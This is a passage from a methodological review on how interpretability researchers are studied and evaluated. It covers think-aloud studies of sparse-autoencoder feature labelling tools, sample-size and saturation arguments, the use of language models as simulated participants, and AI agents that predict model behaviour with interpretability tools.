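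Searches found no study in which experts thought aloud while predicting a model's outputs, judging whether they were correct and judging whether the model relied on a bias. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) covers part of this, as participants thought aloud while predicting an AI's outputs. One kind of explanation gave each input a weight, and the AI's answer depended on whether the weighted inputs added up to a positive or a negative number. Some participants skipped the multiplication and estimated the total by eye. Another participant realised that one input mattered more than they had thought.

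### How people label an SAE feature

Four of the six studies use SAE features. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer of the model represents every token as a long list of numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the list from a larger set of units, of which only a few are active at once:

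$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the original list, $f$ holds the activation of every feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most of $f$ at zero. For the news classifier in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), $x$ had 768 numbers and $f$ had 6,144, but only eight features could be active for any one token. This limit encourages each feature to stand for a single concept, though it doesn't guarantee it.

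Training does not name the features, so a person labels each one by reading passages that activate it and looking for what they have in common. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics. Another activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests spelling mistakes.

The label a person gives a feature depends on which passages they see. One feature in the news classifier activated most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general, so someone who saw only the strongest examples would label it too narrowly. To avoid this, Kim, Lee and colleagues divided the range of activation strengths into four parts and took five examples from each.

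An SAE often has 16,384 features or more, far too many for people to label by hand. Language models therefore write most of the labels, and some of these are wrong or vague.

### Predicting when a feature will activate

A good label for a feature should let someone predict which new texts will activate it. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tested this with 24 AI experts from their own organisation. The experts worked with language models in a range of technical roles, so they were not all interpretability researchers. They completed an unsupervised online survey of about ten minutes and did not think aloud.

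The study compared labels in ordinary English with semantic regexes, a compact notation for patterns in text. In this notation, the label for one feature amounts to "a time, followed by exactly 'p.m.'". Each expert saw three labels of each kind, all for different features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each label, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The researchers then ran the phrases through the network and calculated

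$$\text{Score} = \max\big(a(p_1),\, a(p_2),\, a(p_3)\big) - a(c)$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $p_1$ to $p_3$ are the phrases meant to activate it, and $c$ is the near miss. For example, if the three phrases produce activations of 2, 9 and 7 and the near miss produces 1, the score is 8. The score ignores the two weaker phrases, so one good guess out of three is enough.

People scored at least as well with the semantic regexes on 9 of the 12 features. This is weak evidence of a general advantage, because only about six people saw each feature in each format, and if the formats were equally good, the semantic regexes would still come out ahead on nine or more of the 12 features about 7% of the time. Boggust and colleagues say they wanted to learn how experts interpret labels, not to produce another estimate of reliability.

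The phrases people wrote are more informative. The English label for the "p.m." feature described times "in the 'p.m.' format". One expert took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", but everyone who saw the semantic regex included it. For another feature, the semantic regex contained only "days of the week", and many people wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English label included specific events, so people wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

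The researchers chose features for which both labels were accurate, so the results show how the format of an accurate label affects people's predictions. They don't show how well experts would predict with the mix of accurate and inaccurate labels they normally have.

Other studies have used simpler versions of this test. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a feature's label and chose which of two texts activated it. With labels from the best method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 out of 50 features, compared with 25 expected from guessing. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants worked out what two features of an image network responded to, then predicted how strongly other images would activate them. Participants took an average of 25 minutes for the two features.

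An expert who can predict a feature's activation may still be unable to predict the network's output. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that tests of activation prediction are correlational and may miss a feature's effect on the output. If the snow classifier had a feature that activated on snow, an expert could predict its activation perfectly without knowing whether it affected the label. Even a feature that does affect the output often explains only part of the network's behaviour because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, many behaviours come from several components acting together across layers.

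### Sorting good labels from bad ones

Kim, Lee and colleagues gave three interpretability researchers a different task. Two were PhD students and one had a master's degree, and they had one to three years' experience in the field. In three-hour sessions, they used the DECODE tool to diagnose problems with 16,384 features from Google's Gemma 2 language model. For each feature, the tool showed passages that activated it, labels written by three language models and automated scores for those labels. The paper does not report that the researchers thought aloud.

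The experts could not inspect every feature. They gave 88, 85 and 106 features a final category by hand, and a classifier trained on each expert's decisions sorted the rest. The table shows the final totals.

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels match the pattern in the passages | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no clear pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
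| Missed syntax | The labels miss a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels miss a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three experts found that noisy features were a much more common problem than bad labels. If they are right, researchers would gain more from retraining the SAE than from improving the labels. But the experts' close agreement on the two largest categories may come partly from the software, whose default settings were meant to produce a roughly even split between features with adequate and inadequate labels.

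The experts differed most on the rarer categories. Expert 2's total for missed syntax was 17 times expert 1's, though they had put only six and three features in this category by hand. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the classifiers generalised from these few decisions.

Agreement between experts ranged from .48 to .66 (Cohen's kappa). They mainly differed in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained rather than noisy. If these figures come from features that both experts in a pair sorted by hand, each pair's figure is based on only 16 to 25 features.

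To score the labels, one of the paper's authors and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 categorised the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. They worked separately and without seeing the experts' choices, and the author then read Claude's reasons before settling on an answer. For each category, the researchers calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of features the expert put in the category that belong there, and $R$ is the share of features belonging there that the expert found. They then averaged the five results, so rare categories counted as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. The experts' own decisions scored .60 to .65, while those of their classifiers scored .23 to .29.

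As Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge, these scores measure agreement with the author's reading of the categories, not accuracy about the network. They are still useful for comparing people with automation. The experts found between 67% and 87% of the noisy features, while a baseline that relied on automated scores found only 10% and called most of the others well explained.

Researchers can check experts' accounts of particular features more directly. Expert 1 noticed that one feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Anyone can test this by giving the network more words beginning with "sta".

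The order in which experts read the material also seemed to affect their judgments. Expert 2 read a summary of the labels before reading the passages. For one feature, the summary was "missing", and the expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. Later, after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted", the expert decided the labels were right. The same thing happened with two more features. The other two experts read the passages first and did not show this pattern. With only three people, the difference could come from the individuals rather than the reading order, but it is a good reason to ask experts what pattern they see before showing them a label.

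### Searching for faults aloud

In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) had 16 people think aloud while they examined a neural network's answers to questions about images, its written explanations, and three automated scores for each explanation. All the participants had experience developing or evaluating machine-learning models, and 12 were PhD students. They had ten minutes to find as many faulty explanations or doubtful scores as they could.

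Each participant did this once with ExCritique, an interactive tool, and once with a spreadsheet-like display, using different images each time. They flagged an average of 2.44 examples with the tool and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. The difference was statistically significant (p = .04), but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.47, so the true benefit could be negligible.

Nobody independently checked whether the flagged examples were faulty. If someone flags four examples with the tool and two with the spreadsheet, but two of the four are false alarms, the tool has not helped them find more faults. The task also did not test how well people could judge whether the network's answers were right, since ExCritique users could filter the examples by correctness.

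The spoken comments helped find weaknesses in the automated scores. Several people objected to a score that counted how many relevant things from the picture an explanation mentioned. In one example from the paper, the network wrongly described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, but the explanation got full marks on this score because it mentioned both animals.

Hossain and colleagues also asked participants to explain each problem and give evidence for it. This goes beyond strict thinking aloud and may have made the participants more thorough than usual.

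### Exploring without a scored test

Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool that ranks SAE features by how strongly they are associated with a classifier's outputs or errors. Five PhD students in interpretability or explainability joined two-hour video calls. After a lesson and some practice questions, they spent 30 minutes freely exploring a classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. The paper does not report that the students thought aloud. The researchers drew their themes from interviews held afterwards and did not score any predictions.

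The students liked the rankings but wanted to see whole articles instead of short extracts. Some found features that were active when the classifier made many errors, but the errors looked reasonable. From an extract, they couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article had the wrong topic label in the dataset. Some also had trouble reproducing a feature's behaviour with their own text, partly because words outside the extract can affect the activation, so even a copied extract may not activate the feature in the same way. Another student thought the tool was good but would be limited by the quality of the SAEs.

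Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show correlation, not causation. Even a perfect reading of the rankings would therefore not establish what the classifier relies on. For example, a feature for sports statistics might be active in articles labelled "Sports" because such articles contain statistics, while the classifier bases its answer on team names.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, present a tool that lets people test a feature's causal effect by strengthening or weakening it and seeing how the language model's text changes. Twelve undergraduate and master's students in computer science tried the tool, three of whom had done research on explainability. They had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a topic of their choice. The paper does not report thinking aloud or how many students found a suitable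 feature. Their ratings averaged between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5 on all ten questions.

The think-aloud interviews in *XALIGN* used a random forest instead of a neural network. The three experts first answered some questions to check that they could read the display, then discussed what the model was doing and rated the tool. The meteorological data expert, who knew less about explanation methods, found it harder to relate the two kinds of explanation on the screen. The paper reports no scored predictions.

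### Understanding the network or liking the tool?

| Study | Participants | Thinking aloud | What the researchers scored | What the results are mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggust and colleagues | 24 AI experts | No | Predictions of a feature's activation | Understanding of single features |
| Kim, Lee and colleagues | 3 interpretability researchers | None reported | Agreement with categories set by an author and an AI | Judgements of features and labels |
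| Hossain and colleagues | 16 people with machine-learning experience | Yes, with reasons | Number of suspected faults, unchecked | Use of the tool |
| Kerrigan and colleagues | 5 PhD students | None reported | Usability ratings | Use of the tool |
| Li and colleagues | 12 students | None reported | Ratings | Liking of the tool |
| *XALIGN* | 3 experts | Yes | Ratings | Liking of the tool |

Only the first study directly supports a claim that people understood something about a network, because the network's activity determined the scores. The second gives partial support. Its experts made specific, testable claims about features, but their scores depend on one author's judgement.

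People can still learn about a network with a tool that researchers have evaluated only by ratings. In one worked example for ConceptViz, a user found a feature that a language model had labelled as references to plants. One passage that strongly activated it used "plant" to mean a factory. The user suspected that the feature responded mainly to the word itself, and tested this on new text. The evidence for that conclusion is how the feature responded, which doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the tool.

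People's ratings of a tool may not match how well they understand the model, even within a single session. In XALIGN, all three experts strongly agreed that they would use the tool with other data, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure. Similarly, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, people gave high ratings to explanations that combined several methods, but these explanations did not clearly improve their predictions. The ExCritique results showed the reverse. People flagged more problems with the tool than with the spreadsheet, but gave the spreadsheet a slightly higher usability score (72.5 against 69.7 out of 100).

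Ratings also depend on the rater's expertise. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), people with three levels of expertise rated explanations. For one system, beginners rated the explanations 4.29 out of 5 for correctness, while experts rated them 3.63. A tool that students rate at 4.5 might therefore get a lower score from experienced researchers.

Two experts can agree that a feature description sounds right even when neither could use it to predict what the feature will do, and careful rating procedures don't remove this problem. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two SAE researchers rated the plausibility of feature descriptions without seeing each other's ratings or the automated scores. They agreed on whether the description was plausible for 92.5% of features.

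### Researchers who test their own tools

In all six studies, the researchers tested a tool they had made. They chose the tasks, taught people to use the tool and interpreted the results, so they had many opportunities to favour it without meaning to. Participants may also be polite about a tool when they talk to its designers. Hossain and colleagues reduced this risk by giving both interfaces neutral names. Scores that come from the network are a stronger protection, because a participant's politeness doesn't affect whether a feature activates.

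Boggust et al. recruited colleagues who were experts of the kind that would use feature labels at work. They answered anonymously and unsupervised, which limited social pressure. But people in one organisation may share habits and vocabulary that make a label clearer to them than to others.

Outsiders avoid some of these problems, though they can be hard to find. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) recruited two experts who had played no part in developing its tool. They thought aloud while answering questions with checkable answers, such as which class a random forest misclassified most. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers first judged whether features were interpretable, then recruited 16 outsiders to reduce their own bias. These outsiders were more independent but had no specialised knowledge of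 the field.

Small studies with friendly participants can be well justified. Many are formative, meant to improve a design. XALIGN describes its evaluation as formative, and Kerrigan and colleagues call theirs a pilot. If one expert can't find a button, that is reason enough to move it, whatever other users think. Kim, Lee and colleagues also argue that their field is so new, and their task so demanding, that watching a few experts closely is more useful than a controlled experiment.

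The most useful results of these studies were the experts' complaints, which they are unlikely to have made out of politeness. The XALIGN experts wanted to compare the model's three classes side by side, so the researchers added a view for this, though they haven't yet evaluated it. The DECODE experts found the final choice between three categories the hardest part, and the researchers suggested splitting it into two simpler decisions.

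The defence does not cover claims about understanding. Li and colleagues conclude that their tool helped people "build a complete mental model of a feature interpretation", but their only evidence is ratings and comments. They could have tested this claim with little extra work. ConceptViz and SAEfarer both let people type in text and see whether a feature activates, and one of the DECODE experts asked for the same function. If researchers asked people to predict each result before seeing it, they could score the predictions.

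## How much can a handful of experts establish?

Suppose five model experts think aloud while each predicts the snow classifier's labels for 20 photographs. Scoring all 100 predictions still leaves a sample of only five experts. Whether five are enough depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

| Claim | Example | What five experts can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| This can happen | An expert can read a heatmap's colours the wrong way round | One well-documented case proves it |
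| This is how it happens | Experts misread the colours because they are used to another scale | A few detailed protocols can suggest the mechanism, and further trials can test it |
| This is how often it happens | One expert in ten misreads the colours | A very rough range |
| This method beats that one | Experts predict better with counterfactuals than with heatmaps | Evidence of a large, consistent difference, if there is one |

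If an expert says "blue is what it's looking at" when the legend gives blue the opposite meaning, that one case shows that experts can misread heatmaps, even if fifty others read the colours correctly. The expert's words may also suggest a cause, such as being used to software that reverses the colours. The researcher can test this by reversing the colours for the same expert and seeing whether the predictions change. A handful of experts is weaker evidence for claims about how common an error is or which method is better, because those claims also depend on people outside the study.

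### From five experts to all experts

Suppose all five experts discover the snow rule. The share of all experts who would discover it could still be well below 100%. The usual way to find the lower limit is to ask how small that share, $p$, could be before five successes out of five became a very unlikely result:

$$p^5 = .025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = .025^{1/5} \approx .48$$

If all five experts in a study discover a rule, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who would discover it runs from about 48% to 100%, so half of all experts might still miss it. If none of the five discovers the rule, up to 52% of experts might still be able to.

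Rare problems are easy to miss. If a problem affects 10% of experts, the chance of seeing it at least once among $n$ of them is $1 - .9^n$. That is 41% with five experts and 72% with twelve, and it takes 29 experts to reach 95%. Five sessions are a sensible way to look for common problems, but not seeing a problem in them is weak evidence that it is rare.

These figures are valid only if the five are a random sample of all experts, which they almost never are. Five colleagues from one laboratory may have learned to read heatmaps from the same person. Their perfect score would then be evidence about that laboratory, and the interval would be too optimistic for experts elsewhere.

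Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point out that researchers usually want their results to hold for new material as well as new people. In a prediction study, the material includes the photographs and the network itself. A study with 500 experts and one classifier still samples only one network, and the experiments with wolves, leaves and foxes showed how much the value of a heatmap can change from one classifier to the next.

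### A hundred predictions from five people

Five experts with 20 photographs each produce 100 predictions, and it is tempting to analyse them as 100 independent results. They aren't independent, because an expert who has worked out the snow rule will get most of their trials right and one who hasn't will get many wrong. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike one person's trials are. With $k$ experts and $m$ trials each, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is

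$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With five experts, 20 trials and a correlation of .2, this is 100 / 4.8, or about 21.

A correlation of .2 implies substantial differences between experts. If they predict 70% of outputs correctly on average, their true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Some would be near 50% and others near 90%, which is plausible for a task where people either find the rule or don't.

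Suppose the five experts get 70 of the 100 predictions right. If the researcher treats the trials as independent, the 95% interval is 61% to 79%, well above chance. Allowing for the correlation between trials and for having only five experts widens the interval to roughly 42% to 98%, so the experts could come from a population that does no better than chance on average.

For the same total of 100 predictions, it is better to have more people:

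| Experts | Trials each | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 5 | 56 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

Adding trials for the same five experts soon stops helping. However many photographs they see, the effective sample size cannot exceed $k/\rho$, which is 25 here.

Comparisons between methods have the same problem. If six experts use heatmaps and six others use counterfactuals, with 20 trials each and the spread described above, the difference in average accuracy must be about 29 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the same six experts use both methods, differences in their general ability cancel out, and a difference of about 14 points is enough, provided that the advantage of one method over the other is the same for every expert.

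A simpler test counts how many experts did better with each method. If the methods were equally good, all five experts would do better with the same one about 6% of the time. Even a unanimous result from five experts therefore narrowly misses the conventional 5% threshold, though one from six would meet it.

### The case for many trials per expert

The arithmetic above concerns the average expert. A researcher can instead treat each expert as a complete experiment, as is common in vision research, where a few observers may each do hundreds or thousands of trials.

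Suppose one expert predicts 40 outputs with explanations and 40 without, in random order, and gets 32 right with explanations and 20 right without. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 50. That is good evidence that explanations help this expert with these networks, even without data from other experts. If four more experts show the same effect, chance is very unlikely to explain all five results, so the effect is real for at least some experts. However, the 95% interval for the share of experts who would show it still runs from 48% to 100%.

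Averages can also suggest a process that nobody went through. Suppose five experts each guess until they notice the snow and then get everything right, but they notice it on different trials. Their average accuracy rises gradually, even though each expert's accuracy jumps suddenly. If the experts were thinking aloud, the researcher can read what each of them said just before the jump, so verbal protocols are well suited to long sessions with a few people.

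This design doesn't suit some questions. An expert who has discovered the snow rule can't unlearn it, so the trials without explanations soon stop being a fair comparison. The researcher then needs several networks with different rules, which takes more work but also shows whether the result depends on one network. Making eighty predictions aloud would take several sessions, and experts may tire or start working from habit. Running many trials makes each expert's result more precise, but it doesn't make the experts more representative of other people.

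I would add one condition: the researcher should decide on the number of trials beforehand.

 Anyone who stops as soon as a difference looks convincing will find convincing differences too often.

### When do new sessions stop adding anything?

Qualitative researchers usually justify small samples without this arithmetic, most often by appealing to saturation, the point at which further interviews yield nothing new. In *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (2018), Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues trace the idea to grounded theory, a method for building theories from data, where it meant that new data no longer changed the theory. Many researchers now use it to mean that no new themes or codes are appearing.

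The case for saturation is that it ties the sample size to what people actually say, and that common themes do turn up quickly. Vasileiou and colleagues describe several attempts to find out how quickly:

| Study | When saturation came |
|---|---|
| Guest and colleagues, 60 interviews with fairly similar people | Most themes had appeared by the 12th interview |
| Francis and colleagues, categories fixed by a theory | 17th interview |
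| Hennink and colleagues, new issues | 9th interview |
| Hennink and colleagues, full meaning of those issues | 16 to 24 interviews |
| Hagaman and Wutich, themes across several sites and cultures | 20 to 40 interviews |

The two results from Hennink and colleagues are the most useful for think-aloud studies. Nine experts might be enough to hear every common complaint about heatmaps, but understanding the reasons for each complaint could take twice as many.

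The main objection is that researchers often declare saturation without showing it. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, identified four approaches to the concept. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (2024) notes that some authors treat theoretical, thematic and data saturation as the same thing, while others distinguish them. So a paper that reports only that "saturation was reached" doesn't tell readers what stopped changing.

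Francis and colleagues proposed a rule that others can check. Researchers choose an initial number of interviews, such as ten, and then continue until a set number in a row, such as three, add no new themes. They also publish a graph of how the themes accumulated. This is a clear improvement, but three interviews without a new theme are weak evidence that there are none left to find. If one expert in ten holds a certain view, there is a 73% chance that three in a row won't mention it, and a 25% chance that none of the first 13 will.

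*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (2020) describes a measure that divides the number of themes found so far by the number in the finished dataset. A study can reach 100% on this measure and still have missed themes, because the total leaves out any that nobody mentioned.

An alternative is information power, the principle that a study needs fewer participants when each one provides more relevant information. It doesn't require researchers to show that nothing new remains to be found. *General practitioners’ perspectives on barriers and facilitators* (2026) used it to justify interviewing only ten doctors, because the question was narrow and the doctors knew the subject well. An hour-long session in which an interpretability researcher thinks aloud about one classifier would meet both conditions.

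This argument is sound for claims about what can happen and how. But information power has no agreed unit, so a researcher can always decide afterwards that the sample had enough of it. The argument also doesn't support claims about frequency, because ten doctors are too few to show how common something is, however informative they are. These ten came from 987 who had received an email invitation, so they may have been unusually interested in the topic.

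### From a few cases to a theory

Theoretical generalisation means using cases to build or test an account of how something works, without claiming that the cases represent a population. A researcher who hears three experts dismiss heatmaps that contradict their first guess might propose that experts use heatmaps to confirm suspicions. The researcher would then look for the expert most likely to prove this wrong, perhaps someone who has published on the failures of heatmaps. If even that person accepts a heatmap only when it matches their first guess, the theory has passed a harder test than ten typical experts would have provided.

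For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following a team building software around a neural network that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the software with nine infants. The researchers used interviews and observation, not think-aloud sessions or scored predictions. They found that the clinicians came to trust the system once a simple graph helped them compare its estimates with their own assessments, and that they did not need a detailed account of the network's inner workings.

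Three clinicians are enough to refute the claim that clinicians always need such an account. Their example also supports the plausible idea that experts judge a system by checking it against what they already know. But it doesn't establish that their trust is well founded. Nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so the clinicians probably saw the system assess no more than two who did. They also saw each estimate only after deciding on further treatment, so the case can't show what they would do if they saw a conflicting estimate before deciding.

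Theoretical generalisation is risky because a theory built from five people is bound to fit those five. The researcher can test the theory by stating what behaviour would contradict it and then recruiting another expert.

### What researchers do in practice

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies from 2012 to mid-2022. Of these, 194 (88.2%) gave no reason for their sample size. None of the 27 purely qualitative studies gave one, so the debate about saturation had almost no influence on this literature.

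They also found that 68.2% of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. Their rule was strict: a single broad statement anywhere in the main sections was enough, and the present tense could make a statement broad. "Users prefer diverse explanations" counted, while "users preferred" did not. Some authors may have used the present tense carelessly, without believing that their findings applied so broadly.

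Peters and Carman report no evidence that the quantitative papers with broader conclusions had larger samples, but the result was close to significance (p = .061). When they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, the broader papers did have significantly larger samples (p = .027), so the finding on sample size is less firm than the one on the lack of justification.

Their review also left out every study with five or fewer participants, including some expert studies. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, found that 19 of the remaining 27 qualitative studies were aimed only at technical or domain experts, compared with 6 of the 126 quantitative studies. Researchers have mostly used qualitative methods to study experts and quantitative methods to study lay people, which is why there is so little evidence on how often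 experts predict a network correctly.

The best-known figure on this subject needs more care. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* started from 18,254 papers and narrowed them down:

| Stage | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention explainable AI or a similar term | 18,254 | 100% |
| Also contain a phrase about testing with people | 253 | 1.39% |
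| On topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Tested the method with people | 128 | 0.70% |

The paper contains two small inconsistencies. It gives the share of on-topic papers that tested their methods with people as 54% in one place and 56% in another. The underlying count, 128 out of 237, is 54%. Its counts of published papers and preprints add up to 18,233, which is 21 short of the total. Neither inconsistency affects the 0.70% figure.

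The search terms matter far more, because a paper reached the second stage only if its title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "user feedback". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have counted, and the 0.70% is a minimum. McAreavey and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 312 papers in which 22% reported user studies, but that survey covered a narrower set of papers. The true share for the whole field is probably between the two figures, and either way most papers don't test their explanations on anyone.

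### Can simulated participants make up the numbers?

Some researchers have proposed using language models in place of human participants because the models can complete a questionnaire in seconds. This is appealing for studies of interpretability researchers, who have little spare time.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this on output prediction in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used language models as the participants, which predicted how a text classifier would label short biographies, film reviews, news stories and expressions of emotion. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them. Always giving the true label would therefore score 50%.

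On several of these datasets, the simulated participants scored above 70% when they saw only the names of the possible labels, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. To score 70%, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts mislead both. Adding explanations usually changed the scores only slightly. For one set of professions, the average score was 71.2% whether participants saw a sensible description of what the classifier associated with dentists ("teeth", "board-certified") or an unhelpful one ("Scholarship", "Professor").

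This is the machine version of naming the animal. An instruction to simulate the classifier didn't cure it, and generally made the scores worse.

Hiding the label names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", created a different problem, because an explanation could then score well just by revealing which class was which. Poché and colleagues tested a sham explanation that did only this, and it beat every real explanation method despite containing nothing about how the classifier worked. For the snow classifier, an equivalent sham would tell participants that Class 0 means "husky" without mentioning snow.

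The simulators were all fairly small models, with up to 15 billion parameters, that answered without reasoning first. Stronger models might follow the explanations more closely, but they might also be better at the original task, which would make them more likely to take the shortcut. For now, a simulated participant's score can't replace an expert's, but it can expose a bad test. If a language model does well without explanations, an expert might too, and the researcher should choose harder trials before taking up experts' time.

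In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had the more modest goal of testing whether language models would rank explanations by usefulness in the same order as people had, even if the scores differed. They had 14 models do adapted versions of five human studies and compared the rankings with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and -1 the reverse. The average correlation was .65.

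That is encouraging, but less so than it looks. Three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank, and a random order of three has a rank correlation of .5 or higher with the human ranking half the time. The analysis also didn't account for uncertainty in the human rankings. One of these rankings came from Chen and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, where only half of the 26 participants did the relevant task. None of the five studies had people predict a neural network's output.

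Only one of the studies used professionals. Its 70 healthcare workers used one of three displays to improve a model's training data, and the study measured the accuracy of the retrained model. For this study, only 5 of the 14 language models produced rankings that matched the human ranking clearly enough for the interval to lie above zero, and two leaned towards the opposite order. Kenny and colleagues say that their method should complement tests with people, not replace them. It could help narrow ten candidate displays to three before experts test them, though it might eliminate a display that only experts find useful.

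### What it would take to count a simulated expert

Hullman and colleagues explain that even if a language model matched people closely on past studies, this wouldn't justify counting its answers as human ones. Small errors can seriously distort the results if they are related to whatever the researcher is comparing. If simulated experts slightly overrate counterfactuals and slightly underrate heatmaps, their answers may be accurate on average and still favour the wrong one. In one demonstration they cite, labels from a language model were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

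The model must also not have seen the material before. This rules out the snow classifier, since a language model has probably read about wolves and huskies in that study and could mention snow without learning anything from the trials. Simulated answers also tend to vary less than real ones, so a simulated panel would probably understate the differences between experts that make small samples uncertain.

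The alternative is to use simulated answers to sharpen an estimate that comes from people. Researchers collect human and simulated answers to the same questions, measure the gap, and correct for it. For an average, one version of the formula is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} - \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{shared}} - \bar{f}_{\text{extra}})$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the human average, $\bar{f}_{\text{shared}}$ is the model's average when simulating those same people, $\bar{f}_{\text{extra}}$ is its average for a much larger simulated group, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the simulation gets. Suppose real experts predict 65% of outputs correctly, their simulated counterparts 75%, and a thousand further simulated experts 80%. The simulation suggests that the real experts were a slightly weak group, by five points. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate rises to 70%, and with $\lambda = .5$ to 67.5%. The model's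 habit of scoring too high drops out, because it affects both simulated groups.

Adding simulated answers to human ones has so far produced small gains. In a study of moral dilemmas, 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. In two social surveys with 100 human answers, the gain was up to 14%. At that rate, twelve experts would be equivalent to fewer than fourteen. That estimate is optimistic, because the correction is reliable only when there are enough human answers to measure how far the simulated ones differ from them, and a dozen is too few. The method makes large studies somewhat cheaper, but it helps least when a study has few participants.

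Hullman and colleagues think simulation can help in exploratory work, such as finding confusing instructions before a study begins, but they warn that it can also produce false leads. In one large comparison, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from published experiments, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none.

### AI agents that predict for themselves

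An AI agent can also make predictions without imitating a person. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, used agents to test whether tools that read a network's internal activity help predict its behaviour.

They began with CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in a language model's replies to real prompts and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 replies from Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code that generates random numbers. When CHIVE renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the mistake, so the original names had apparently caused it.

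A second agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and each proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. CHIVE had run every edit, so the correct answers were known. Some predictors could also use one of three tools: SAE features, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes the network's activity in words), or an activation oracle (which answers questions about that activity).

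The table shows results for 1,294 questions about Gemma 3. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't, so guessing would score .5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | .814 | .810 | .808 | .812 |
| GPT-5.5 | .819 | .810 | .812 | .809 |
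| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .793 | .784 | .654 | .746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse at predicting. Changing how many times Claude could use the tools made no real difference. The results were similar with a second, smaller target model.

The predictors did use the tools' output, which changed 8% to 16% of Claude's answers. But the output usually described the suspicious part of the prompt and the odd behaviour separately, without connecting them. For the natural-language autoencoder, an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared in only 3 of 479 cases where the edit had an effect. The predictor tended to treat the missing connection as evidence that the edit would do nothing, which made it more accurate when the edit had no effect and less accurate when it did.

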